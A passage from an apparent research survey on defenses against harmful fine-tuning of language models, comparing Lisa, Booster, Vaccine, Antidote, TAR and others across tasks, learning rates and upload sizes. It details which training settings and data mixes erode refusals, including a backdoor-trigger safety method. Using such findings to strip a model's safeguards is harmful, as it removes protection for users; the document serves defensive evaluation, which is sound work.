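| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 95.2 | 84.9 | 60.8 |

Lisa's loss ranges from about one point to 19. STAR-DSS is 11 points more accurate than Lisa on Llama 3.1 and 24 points less accurate on Mistral. The task, data and team are the same throughout, so changing the model is enough to reverse a ranking.

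The older results contain similar reversals. On GSM8K, Lisa was the most accurate of the five safety-trained methods on Mistral-7B but the least accurate on OPT-2.7B, where it scored 2.4% against 6.6% for plain fine-tuning. Safety rankings also change with the model. In *Antibody*'s GSM8K runs with 20% harmful data, Lisa was safer than Booster on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B but less safe on Qwen-2-7B. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* found that existing defenses behaved inconsistently across three newer models fine-tuned on GSM8K.

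A provider can deal with this problem more easily than with the choice of task, because it knows which models it sells and can rerun the comparison on each, but it can't know in advance what every customer will upload.

### How the task changes the harmful score

The harmful score of an undefended model also depends on the harmless data in the upload. In the Booster experiments, plain fine-tuning with the same 10% of harmful data gave a harmful score of 33.7 when the rest came from SST2 but only 14.8 when it came from GSM8K, so a defense had less than half as much harm to prevent on the math task.

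On SST2, a dataset of film reviews, the harmful examples seem to cause nearly all the damage. Huang and colleagues compared training on SST2 alone with training on harmful data alone, and only the harmful data raised the harmful score much. A defense that deals only with harmful examples, as Booster does, can therefore prevent almost all the damage on SST2. It would be less effective on an upload whose harmless examples also weaken refusals.

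In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested one such case, in which the customer's data resembles the safety training data. They took versions of Llama 2 with no safety training and taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, varying only the choice of safety examples.

Hsiung and colleagues chose the safety examples by comparing internal representations. They ran each safety example and each of the customer's examples through a model without safety training and recorded its final internal state at the last word of the answer. They used these states to calculate the average cosine similarity between each safety example and the customer's data. They trained one model on the most similar safety examples, one on the least similar and one on a random selection.

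After fine-tuning on harmless data, the models trained on the most similar safety examples were usually the least safe. With 5,000 safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions, had a harmful score of 44.7 when those examples were the most similar and 39.7 when they were the least similar. After fine-tuning on SAMSum's conversation summaries, the scores were 39.0 and 35.7. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the SAMSum gap was 10.3 points (80.3 against 70.0). But the larger models trained on similar examples were already about six points less safe, on average, before fine-tuning, so the customer's data probably caused only part of that gap.

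These experiments keep the customer's task fixed and change the safety data. A provider instead has one set of safety data and many customers. It seems reasonable to infer that customers whose data looks most like the safety data are at the greatest risk. However, Hsiung and colleagues didn't test any professional data, and the effect they found is modest compared with the damage from fine-tuning itself.

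The form of the answers can also affect safety. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 groups of similar examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 examples from a group of requests for lists. The model had already been trained on their full safety set, but its harmful score rose from 3.3 to 69.7. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised it only to 64.0. Professionals write many lists, such as discharge instructions and due-diligence checklists, and a provider that tested its defense only on one-word labels would miss this danger.

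The same paper contains one of the clearest changes in rank between two tasks. Hsiung and colleagues tested two existing defenses that add safety examples to the customer's data. SafeInstr adds them as they are. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) attaches a secret phrase to them, which the model learns to associate with safe answers. For models that had started with 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples, the harmful scores were:

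| Defense | Alpaca | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| SafeInstr | 30.7 | 6.3 |
| BEA | 13.0 | 21.7 |

BEA was much safer on instructions (Alpaca), and SafeInstr was much safer on summaries (SAMSum). The gaps are too large to dismiss as noise, and the same swap occurred with the similar and dissimilar safety examples. Hsiung and colleagues had no stake in either defense, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than most. It is limited, however, because the swap disappeared on the 7-billion-parameter model with the full safety set, where both defenses scored below 3 on SAMSum, and because the two datasets differ in size as well as in kind. Alpaca has 52,000 examples and SAMSum 16,000, so adding a fixed percentage of safety examples gave each defense fewer of them on SAMSum.

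### Fitting the defense to the upload

If no fixed defense is best for every task, a provider could use one that adjusts to each upload. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Delta*, argue that existing defenses can't handle the range of sizes and tasks in customers' data, and often give up usefulness for safety or the reverse. Their method lets the customer's fine-tuning run normally, then estimates how much the resulting weight changes reduce safety. It selects which changes to keep, aiming for the most usefulness within a limit on the total safety loss, and adds a correction meant to restore some of the safety that is still missing. They report that this kept models safe on four datasets without reducing the gain from harmless data.

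Limiting the total safety loss is a sensible way to handle unknown tasks, because the method can keep nearly everything from an upload that does little damage and discard more from a more damaging one. The method's success depends on how well it estimates the damage from unfamiliar data.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes the rule behind Safe LoRA, the defense that erased a Qwen model's gain on GSM8K but barely affected SST2. Safe LoRA calculates what an update would look like if it could move the weights only in directions associated with safety training. It keeps the original update if the two versions are similar enough and otherwise uses the restricted one. Updates for skills that require the weights to move in other directions are therefore more likely to be replaced, and a threshold that leaves a film-review model almost unchanged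 can remove most of what a model gained from fine-tuning on another task.

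## Learning rate, number of examples and length of training

How far fine-tuning moves a model's weights depends on the training settings as well as on the task. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. With AdamW, the usual optimizer in these experiments, one step changes each trained number by roughly the learning rate. A rough limit on how far any number can move is therefore

learning rate × steps, where steps = examples × passes / batch size

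and the batch size is how many examples the model sees per step. For *Booster*, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on the customer's data with a learning rate of 0.00001, 1,000 examples, 20 passes and a batch size of 10. That makes 2,000 steps and a limit of 0.02. Their safety training used a learning rate of 0.0005 and 5,000 examples, which gives a limit of 5. So the customer's data had 1/250 as much room to change the model as the safety data did. Real movements are smaller because steps partly cancel out, but the comparison shows how gentle the usual test is.

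### Why an easy task allows gentle training

Huang and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.00001 for their survey because it did little harm and was enough to learn SST2. They chose 20 passes because the loss on the fine-tuning data was almost zero by then. Both reasons depend on how the model behaved on SST2's film reviews. A model can learn most of what SST2 tests while its weights stay close to where they started, so nobody running that test has a reason to use a higher learning rate or more passes.

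Light fine-tuning makes a defense look stronger than it is. The model still refuses harmful requests partly because its weights have hardly changed. Vaccine and Booster also prepare a model only for small disturbances. Vaccine limits the size of the disturbances it trains against, and Booster simulates a single harmful training step. Comparing a defense with plain fine-tuning at the same settings corrects for some of this, but it can't show whether the defense's advantage would last through heavier training.

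These settings have become common. *Antibody* uses the same learning rate, number of passes and number of examples for most of its tests, and *Beyond Average Safety* (September 2026) uses them for every defense it compares. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) has about the same limit per 1,000 examples, by the formula above. Its peak learning rate is higher, at 0.00005, but it makes only three passes and lowers the rate as training goes on.

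### Raising the learning rate

The *Antidote* experiments tested earlier defenses under heavier training. They used Llama2-7B and 5,000 examples, of which 1,000 were harmful, and made 20 passes over GSM8K's math problems at five learning rates. Each cell gives the harmful score and then the accuracy:

| Learning rate | Plain fine-tuning | Vaccine | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 52.8 / 4.3 | 46.5 / 1.8 | 52.3 / 4.0 | 53.5 / 4.1 |
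| 0.000001 | 70.3 / 14.0 | 66.0 / 10.9 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 61.8 / 11.2 |
| 0.00001 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 65.6 / 17.5 |
| 0.0001 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 65.3 / 16.1 |
| 0.001 | 79.8 / 23.3 | 77.5 / 25.8 | 77.3 / 24.7 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

With 1,000 harmful examples in the upload, Vaccine gave almost no protection at the usual small learning rate of 0.00001 or above it. Lisa protected the model at that rate but limited its math accuracy. To match the accuracy of plain fine-tuning, Lisa needed a rate ten times higher, and at that rate it was less than five points safer than plain fine-tuning.

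*Antidote* concludes that good accuracy requires a sufficiently large learning rate. The table supports this for Lisa, but for plain fine-tuning a rate of 0.00001 was already large enough, and higher rates did not improve accuracy.

Comparing methods at the same learning rate can also overstate a defense's benefit when the defended model has learned less. At a learning rate of 0.00001, Lisa's harmful score is 15.7 points lower than that of plain fine-tuning. But plain fine-tuning at 0.000001 reaches about the same math accuracy as Lisa at 0.00001 (14.0% against 13.6%), and its harmful score is only 5.9 points higher than Lisa's. More than half of Lisa's apparent advantage therefore disappears when the two models have similar accuracy.

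The number of passes had a similar effect. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Lisa had a harmful score of 54.8 after five passes, but its math accuracy was 4.5%, so it had learned almost nothing. After ten passes, its accuracy was 21.7% and its harmful score was 71.5. Plain fine-tuning reached 21.0% accuracy in one pass. LDIFS, a defense that penalizes changes in the model's internal representations, never exceeded 6.1% accuracy, even after 40 passes.

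The problem appeared even on SST2 when there were few examples. With 2,000 examples, Lisa's accuracy on film reviews was 49.5% and its harmful score was 54.0. With 3,000, they were 91.2% and 64.3. These runs used a penalty 100 times stronger than the one Huang and colleagues chose for Lisa in *Booster*, where it learned SST2 from 1,000 examples without trouble. A provider could weaken the penalty for customers with little data, but it would need to know that the penalty was too strong for them.

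Antidote itself repairs the model after fine-tuning, so that the training settings matter less. It runs harmful examples through the finished model and scores each weight by its absolute size times the size of the input it receives. It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, 5% of them in the case of GSM8K. The harmful score rose much less with the learning rate than it did for the other methods, but the pruning cost between three and six points of accuracy at every rate that taught the model any math. (The paper's text puts the average loss at 0.38 points, but its own table gives about 3.5.)

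All of these models were unsafe to begin with. Even at the lowest learning rate, where they learned almost nothing, they gave harmful answers to about half of the harmful prompts. The results are therefore better evidence that protection wears off than they are of how much protection would remain in a well-trained commercial model.

#### Later tests

Most later work confirms that how well defenses work depends on the settings. *AsFT* (2025) reports that SafeInstr and BEA, which add safety examples to the customer's data, kept harmful scores low only within a narrow range of learning rates. Antibody's harmful score stayed below 10 for up to 100 passes, but it began to rise significantly at a learning rate of 0.0001, the default in the *Antidote* experiments.

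Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, ran the largest of these tests, under harsher conditions than a fine-tuning service would face. Their attacker has the model's weights and trains for three passes on 9,000 harmful examples and no harmless data. The researchers tested six defenses, including Vaccine and Booster, on four models at three learning rates. The attack made all 72 defended models more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest rate, 0.0001, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

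One defense, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr-7B, where its score never rose above 0.069. But the defended Zephyr started with a much lower average on general multiple-choice tests, 42.5% compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. Each run used a single random seed. A mostly harmless upload would probably weaken a defense more slowly, but Zloczower and colleagues give a good reason not to conclude that a defense is durable after testing it with only one training budget.

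Booster can work well when the attack is weak. In *TamperBench* (2026), an attack limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data raised the harmfulness score of an undefended Qwen3-8B to 0.56. Booster, with settings tuned for the purpose, cut that to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, the score with Booster was still 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, no defense in the comparison kept the score below 0.82.

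Researchers disagree more about the effect of extra passes through the training data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca's harmless instructions, the share of answers with the worst harm rating fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* contrasts Qi and colleagues' findings with another team's finding that harm generally rose with more passes. It also notes that few studies have varied the learning rate or the optimizer.

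### More examples, and more harmful ones

In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the SST2 upload, keeping 10% of it harmful:

| Examples (harmful) | Plain: HS | Lisa: HS | Vaccine: HS | Booster: HS | Vaccine: FA | Booster: FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50) | 13.6 | 10.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 90.4 | 92.7 |
| 1,000 (100) | 33.7 | 23.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| 1,500 (150) | 63.9 | 33.5 | 53.6 | 20.1 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
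| 2,000 (200) | 74.0 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 33.6 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| 2,500 (250) | 75.3 | 51.5 | 73.8 | 50.9 | 94.4 | 94.6 |

Vaccine and Booster both look excellent with 500 fine-tuning examples, but with 2,500, Vaccine is barely safer than no defense and Booster no longer outperforms Lisa. Most papers test with 1,000 examples, where Booster still looks very good.

With Booster, five times as much data raised accuracy on film reviews by only two points, so a provider could cap uploads at 500 examples with little loss to a customer training on that task. A customer training on math would lose more accuracy. On GSM8K, going from 500 to 2,000 examples raised Booster's accuracy from 13.7% to 21.3%, but it also raised its harmful score from 3.6 to 38.5. Lisa's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 16.1%, and its harmful score rose only from 4.4 to 9.8. Booster was better than Lisa on both scores with 500 examples,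 but with 2,000 it was more accurate and much less safe.

Applying Booster before fine-tuning and Lisa during it protected the model better. The harmful score was at most 2.1 at all of these sizes. Accuracy with 2,000 examples was 16.1%, the same as for Lisa alone.

It would be wrong to read the SST2 table as the effect of data size alone. At a fixed harmful ratio, a larger upload also contains more harmful examples. Huang and colleagues' other runs make it possible to separate the two roughly, because they also tested 1,000 examples of which 200 were harmful:

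| Upload | Plain: HS | Lisa: HS | Vaccine: HS | Booster: HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, 100 harmful | 33.7 | 23.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 examples, 200 harmful | 61.7 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| 2,000 examples, 200 harmful | 74.0 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 33.6 |

For each method, about two-thirds of the increase comes from the extra harmful examples. The rest appears when the upload includes another 1,000 film reviews but no more harmful examples. Film reviews do little damage on their own, so the most likely reason is that training on the larger upload takes twice as many steps, most of which still include a harmful example. A cleaner experiment would fix the number of harmful examples at, say, 100 and vary only the number of harmless ones.

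### How the tests compare with real uploads

Customers can upload far more than 1,000 examples, and the public instruction sets Dolly and Alpaca are also much larger than that. Suppose a hospital uploads 15,000 discharge letters, of which 1%, or 150, are harmful. The 1,500-example row above has the same number of harmful examples, and there Vaccine's harmful score was 53.6 and Booster's was 20.1. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, a file with only 1% harmful examples could still do a lot of damage. None of the runs above used such a diluted upload, so this possibility still needs to be tested.

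Professional examples are also longer. *Beyond Average Safety* trains on sequences of at most 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 words, so a forty-page software license wouldn't fit. When harmful examples are mixed into SST2, they make up most of the text the model learns to write, because SST2's own answers are single words. In a file of contract reviews, nearly all of that text would be legal writing, so the harmful examples might have less influence on each training step. If so, tests on SST2's film reviews would exaggerate the danger.

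A provider also can't always count on gentle training settings. Qi and colleagues could vary the number of passes over the data on OpenAI's service, and Tinker's customers control the training entirely. A customer whose model hasn't learned the job will naturally try more passes or a higher learning rate.

### The case for better settings instead of a defense

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the loss of safety often comes from poor training choices rather than an unavoidable trade-off. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless datasets, including Dolly and Alpaca, and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per step. When gentler settings slowed learning, they made more passes over the data. The best settings cut the share of unsafe answers from 15.96% to 4.62% on Dolly and from 18.46% to 8.08% on Alpaca. The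 score on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended conversations, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10 on Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca.

Kim and colleagues then went further by keeping a running average of the weights during training:

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ

The average smooths out abrupt changes, and a larger η gives more weight to earlier values. Averaging cut unsafe answers to 2.70% on Dolly and 3.08% on Alpaca without any safety data. However, too strong an average interfered with learning. At η = 0.4, unsafe answers on Dolly fell to zero, but the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.29.

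Other results support using a lower learning rate. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca for one pass with a batch size of 16. At a learning rate of 0.00005, 46.4% of answers received the worst harm rating, compared with 23.6% at 0.00002. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose to a plateau above 0.00005, and suggests a conservative learning rate as a simple remedy.

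A provider should probably tune its settings before it adopts a more elaborate defense. But Kim and colleagues' evidence comes from harmless data, except for a test with the "absolutely obedient agent" examples, and they measured usefulness mainly by how well models follow general instructions. With their best settings, 13% of a Qwen model's answers and 18% of a Phi model's were still unsafe, and the Llama model answered fewer harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks (74.8% instead of 80.5%). They concede that searching for good settings is expensive. A provider might have to repeat the search for each kind of customer.

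In *Antidote*, lowering the learning rate of plain fine-tuning from 0.00001 to 0.000001 reduced the harmful score by ten points, but it also reduced accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 23.1% to 14.0%. More passes through the training data at the lower rate might have recovered that accuracy, as Kim and colleagues' approach suggests, but all of those runs stopped after 20 passes.

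## Loss of general ability that task accuracy misses

Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's general ability in ways that accuracy on the customer's task doesn't measure. A model could still label film reviews correctly after losing most of its ability in chemistry or law, and testing it on more film reviews would not reveal the loss.

Professional work often needs the new skill and the old abilities together. A hospital might fine-tune a model to sort patients' messages by urgency but still rely on it to know which drugs interact. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of math problems with an extra instruction, such as "use only lowercase letters". A model that loses either the math or the ability to follow the instruction gets the whole answer wrong. In the paper's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by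 33.2 percentage points on average.

A model's score on the new task may not reveal a loss of general ability. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools, with no defense, and then tested nine kinds of ability it already had. Two training settings gave tool-use scores about one point apart, but the model with the higher tool-use score scored more than nine points lower on the general tests.

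Training on labels doesn't necessarily cause this damage. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), Qwen3-8B kept its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on 42,000 one-token labels (59.5% before, 59.6% after). If a defended model has lost general ability, the defense or the safety training may be the cause.

### What defenses cost before any attack

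*TamperBench*, which grew out of SafeTuneBed, mainly measures how easily someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models in its main comparison. *TamperBench* also measures general ability, using 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects and offers up to ten options per question. With that many questions, a score near 45% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

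The comparison includes five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had released with defenses built in. TamperBench also applied seven defenses to three models, mostly using the settings from the original papers. Three of the defenses are new to this report. T-Vaccine is a version of Vaccine that disturbs only the layers that seem to matter most for safety. CTRL rewrites training answers into text that is more predictable to the model. TAR simulates a fine-tuning attack at each step of safety training and adjusts the model to resist it.

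These are the MMLU-Pro scores before any attack or customer fine-tuning:

| Defense | Model | Undefended, % | Defended, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Vaccine and CTRL | Llama-3-8B, base and Instruct | 38–46 | 7–9 |
| TAR, released weights | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | about 45 | about 18 |
| Booster, default settings | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | about 45 | 14 points lower |
| Booster, tuned settings | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | about 45 | 8 points lower |
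| CRL, released weights | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | about 45 | about 45 |

CRL, which groups the model's representations of harmful prompts together, shows that a defense doesn't have to reduce general ability. But it gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks, so preserving general ability is a weak reason to use it.

The models defended with T-Vaccine and CTRL scored below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so forgetting the answers can't be the only reason. The prompts included worked examples, and both models often copied an example instead of answering the question. Removing the examples didn't help. The T-Vaccine model then scored 7%, refusing many harmless questions and getting others wrong. The CTRL model scored 8%, and some of its answers just repeated the word "assistant".

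Answer format explains less of TAR's loss. The TAR model failed to give an answer letter in 22% of its responses, often writing out the text of an option instead. The main text of *TamperBench* attributes 8 points of the 27-point drop to this, but when a language model regraded the answers more leniently, the score rose only 6 points, from 18% to 24%. By either figure, most of the loss came from wrong answers.

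*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, had already reported a substantial loss of general ability. The version meant to block biosecurity knowledge scored 54.7% on unrelated MMLU subjects, against 67.3% with no defense. Much of that loss added little protection. With the weight on the defense cut from 4 to 1, the model scored 62.5% on those subjects, while its average score on hazardous biology questions after attacks rose only from 35.2% to 39.9%.

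Booster's default settings lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points, nearly a third. In the Booster paper's own tests on an older model, average accuracy on the four usual tasks was no lower than with plain fine-tuning. With tuned settings, the MMLU-Pro loss was 8 points, even though the settings were chosen only to reduce harm after a weak attack. That improvement is small and could be partly due to chance, but a search that also rewarded general ability might reduce the loss further.

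### The defense or the safety training?

CTRL's rewriting may not have caused its low score. When the TamperBench team trained the same model on the same mixture of data without the rewriting, the model scored only 3% when tested without worked examples, so the data or the training settings had done the damage. CTRL's own helpfulness measure would not have revealed the problem, because a CTRL model kept a similar score on it despite a large drop on MMLU-Pro.

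*TamperBench* describes no such control for T-Vaccine, but the original settings suggest that one is needed. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) made 20 passes over 2,000 safety examples in batches of 10, at a learning rate of 0.001. By the rough formula used earlier, this safety training had up to 200 times as much room to change the model as the customer's fine-tuning did, though T-Vaccine trains only some layers at each step. That is a reason to test general ability, but it doesn't prove damage. Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how far the weights moved between their runs that caused severe forgetting and those that didn't.

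The usual comparison can also miss damage from heavy safety training, because the undefended baseline in these papers normally goes through safety training too, before plain fine-tuning on the customer's data. If that training destroys general ability, the defended and undefended models both lose it, and comparing their accuracy on film reviews doesn't reveal the loss.

Liu and colleagues measured T-Vaccine's effect on usefulness only by accuracy after fine-tuning. The defended model reached 92.4% on SST2, 86.8% on AG News and 14.0% on GSM8K, 2.4 to 3.6 points below plain fine-tuning. The TamperBench team ran T-Vaccine's code on Llama-2-7B and got 91.2% on the fine-tuning task, so they had probably applied the defense correctly. The very low MMLU-Pro scores came from Llama 3 models, so nobody has shown high task accuracy and very low MMLU-Pro scores in the same model. Still, the results make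 it plausible that a model could label film reviews well after losing most of its ability to answer exam questions.

TamperBench notes that T-Vaccine's designers judged it by accuracy after fine-tuning, so they may never have meant it to work well on ordinary tasks beforehand. That is a fair justification if every customer fine-tunes the model and the fine-tuning restores the lost ability.

### Whether fine-tuning brings the ability back

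Some ability that seems lost is only hidden. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) checked for this by briefly retraining a model on half of the old data and then testing it on the other half. A model that still had the knowledge should do well on the second half, while one that had lost it should score close to zero. Much of the apparently lost knowledge came back. Anyone with the T-Vaccine model could run a similar test with exam questions.

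Customers, however, do not retrain on old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested whether old knowledge can return when a model trains only on new data. They taught a small model invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. In one setup, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined.

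Their explanation begins with what the facts have in common. In a simplified model, the internal representation h of an old fact moves during training at a rate of approximately

dh/dt = −α δ

where α is how much the facts' internal cues overlap and δ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts. Every old fact moves in the same direction, toward the new answers, so the model can't retrieve the old answers even though the differences between the facts survive. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shared shift gets in their way too, and training reverses it. The model's normalization layers, which keep representations at a fixed size, make this reversal possible. Smaller changes to individual facts keep building up, and they cause the slow decline.

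Refusals resemble one another, so heavy training on them might produce a similar shared shift. This is speculation, since Palit and colleagues studied factual recall, not safety training. In a pretrained language model, they found that old facts came back only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers. That is also discouraging for customers, because a film review contains plenty of clues to its label, as does a contract to what its review should cover.

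There is little direct evidence on defended models. TAR's developers tried to improve the version that protects refusals by giving it 100 extra steps of general instruction training. Even after this training, it scored 6.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended conversations, while the undefended model scored 8.1. The developers nevertheless consider its ordinary abilities largely preserved.

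They also fine-tuned two other TAR models on economics text. Scores on school-level economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% for the biosecurity version and from 58.6% to 62.8% for the chemical version, so these models could still improve in a particular subject. But there was no undefended model for comparison, and one might have started higher and gained more. The gains could also be recovered ability, new learning or both.

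In the SafeTuneBed runs, a model defended with Vaccine had almost the same MMLU score after fine-tuning as a model without a defense, which is somewhat reassuring. But those runs used a different model, and nobody measured how much ability fine-tuning had restored. A provider worried about T-Vaccine would need MMLU-Pro scores from before the defense, after the defense and after a customer's fine-tuning. Until someone reports them, it would be unwise to assume that fine-tuning on 1,000 film reviews or contracts can restore a model's knowledge of other subjects.

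### RepNoise and the tests it passed

Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, checked general ability by running Llama-2-7b-chat on seven standard tests before and after applying the defense. MMLU went from 46% to 45%, and the largest drop was two points, on easy science questions. This is much better evidence of general ability than an accuracy score on film reviews, and it suggests that a defense can remove information about harmful answers without broad damage to the model.

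But these tests might miss a loss of writing ability, including the ability to write a usable report. Four of them (MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA) are multiple-choice, and Joshi and colleagues found that scores on these four stayed fairly stable when fine-tuning damaged a model. Most of the losses were in tests where the model had to write something, such as code, a math solution or an answer that followed detailed instructions.

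RepNoise learned to write structured records as well as an undefended model did, which makes a severe loss of writing ability less likely. But it more often gave only partial answers to harmless questions that sounded dangerous, which the seven general tests did not reveal. RepNoise isn't among the defenses in *TamperBench*, so its scores can't be compared directly with those of T-Vaccine or TAR.

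### How far to trust MMLU-Pro

TamperBench justifies relying on MMLU-Pro by showing that other scores usually fall with it. The paper tested eight attacks on each of six models, and in 28 of the 48 cases the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10% of its starting value. Scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, math and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of those 28 cases. A large drop on MMLU-Pro is therefore a good warning of wider damage.

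A stable MMLU-Pro score is less reassuring. The percentages leave out the 20 cases where MMLU-Pro held up better, and some of those models may have lost other abilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning problems raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 61.8% to 69.3% on MMLU-Pro but lowered it from 64.2% to 54.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A law firm that needs every review in its house format might prefer the original model. The TamperBench figures also come from attacked models, and the scores might be related differently after a defense or a customer's fine-tuning.

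LAB-Bench, which covers biology research tasks such as designing protocols and reading figures, is the test in *TamperBench* closest to specialist work. Changes in its score were unrelated to changes in the score on MMLU-Pro, a more general test, so a provider selling to a biology laboratory would learn little from MMLU-Pro about performance on these tasks.

An average over subjects can also hide damage in one of them. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on a set of reasoning problems lowered its MMLU-Pro score by 12.0% in engineering, 3.7% in law, 1.1% in health and 0.1% in business. The subset in *TamperBench* has 560 questions, or about 40 per subject. At a score of 45%, the standard error for one subject is nearly eight points, so the subset could easily miss losses as small as those in law or health.

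Joshi and colleagues offer an improvement that takes little testing. On all three tasks they tried with their main model, the average of MMLU, a math test and a test of refusing harmful prompts led to the same choice of training settings as their full set of nine categories. A provider could run three tests like these on every defended model, since two of them require written answers.

Even a perfect measure of general ability would not show what the customer gained from fine-tuning. When Joshi and colleagues trained on bar-exam questions, the settings with the best combined result raised the exam score by 23.3 points and lowered the average score for other abilities by 9.9 points. When they limited that loss to two points, the best exam gain was 7.3 points. A provider that looked only at general benchmarks would pick the second model, even though its exam gain was less than a third as large.

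## What fine-tuning on medical, legal and financial data shows

Joshi and colleagues' bar-exam runs used professional questions but no defense. One could measure how much a defense reduces a professional customer's gains from fine-tuning by applying Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and RepNoise to the same model, fine-tuning it on film reviews, math problems and a hospital's or law firm's data, and comparing the gains that remain. No published study appears to have done this. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026), which uses Vaccine, Booster and Lisa as baselines, still tests on SST2. A few researchers have come closer to such a comparison with other defenses.

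### Other defenses on law, medicine and science

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* compares ten methods on tasks that include labeling news, solving math problems and answering legal questions from LegalBench-QA. The paper introduces SOT, which compares the model's internal representations of the uploaded examples with those of 50 trusted examples from the same task and 5,000 harmful ones. SOT ranks examples higher if they are close to the trusted set and far from the harmful set, and drops the lowest-ranked fifth. Most of the other methods also select or reweight data. SEAL learns a weight for each example, AlpaGasus keeps examples that a language model grades highly, and DSIR keeps those whose wording resembles a target set.

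Every run fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. These are the results for seven of the methods:

| Method | AG News: harmful answers, % | GSM8K: harmful answers, % | Legal: harmful answers, % | AG News: accuracy, % | Legal: helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 29.1 | 40.3 | 25.9 | 87.6 | 3.81 |
| SafeInstr | 25.6 | 36.8 | 28.5 | 87.2 | 3.83 |
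| SEAL | 28.8 | 39.2 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 3.84 |
| AlpaGasus | 31.0 | 7.5 | 30.5 | 85.6 | 3.78 |
| BDS | 25.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 82.1 | 3.79 |
| DSIR | 9.0 | 7.6 | 17.5 | 75.7 | 3.94 |
| SOT | 5.4 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 85.9 | 3.87 |

AlpaGasus prevented four-fifths of the harm when models were fine-tuned on math problems, but none of it when they were fine-tuned on legal questions. SafeInstr and SEAL were slightly safer than plain fine-tuning on both simple tasks and slightly less safe on the legal one, although with 1,000 harmful prompts, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. SOT, DSIR and BDS reduced harm on all three tasks.

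When all ten methods are ranked by harm, however, the simple tasks predict the legal ranking about as well as they predict each other's, and they do neither very well. Kendall's τ is 0.44 between AG News and the legal questions, 0.29 between GSM8K and the legal questions, and 0.31 between AG News and GSM8K.

The simple test tasks were worse at predicting usefulness. DSIR lost 12 points of accuracy on AG News, so a provider would probably have rejected it, yet it had the highest helpfulness score on legal questions. But a language model gave the helpfulness scores, and they all lie within 0.16 of one another. The comparison also omits the model's score before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell how much of the gain from fine-tuning each defense retained.

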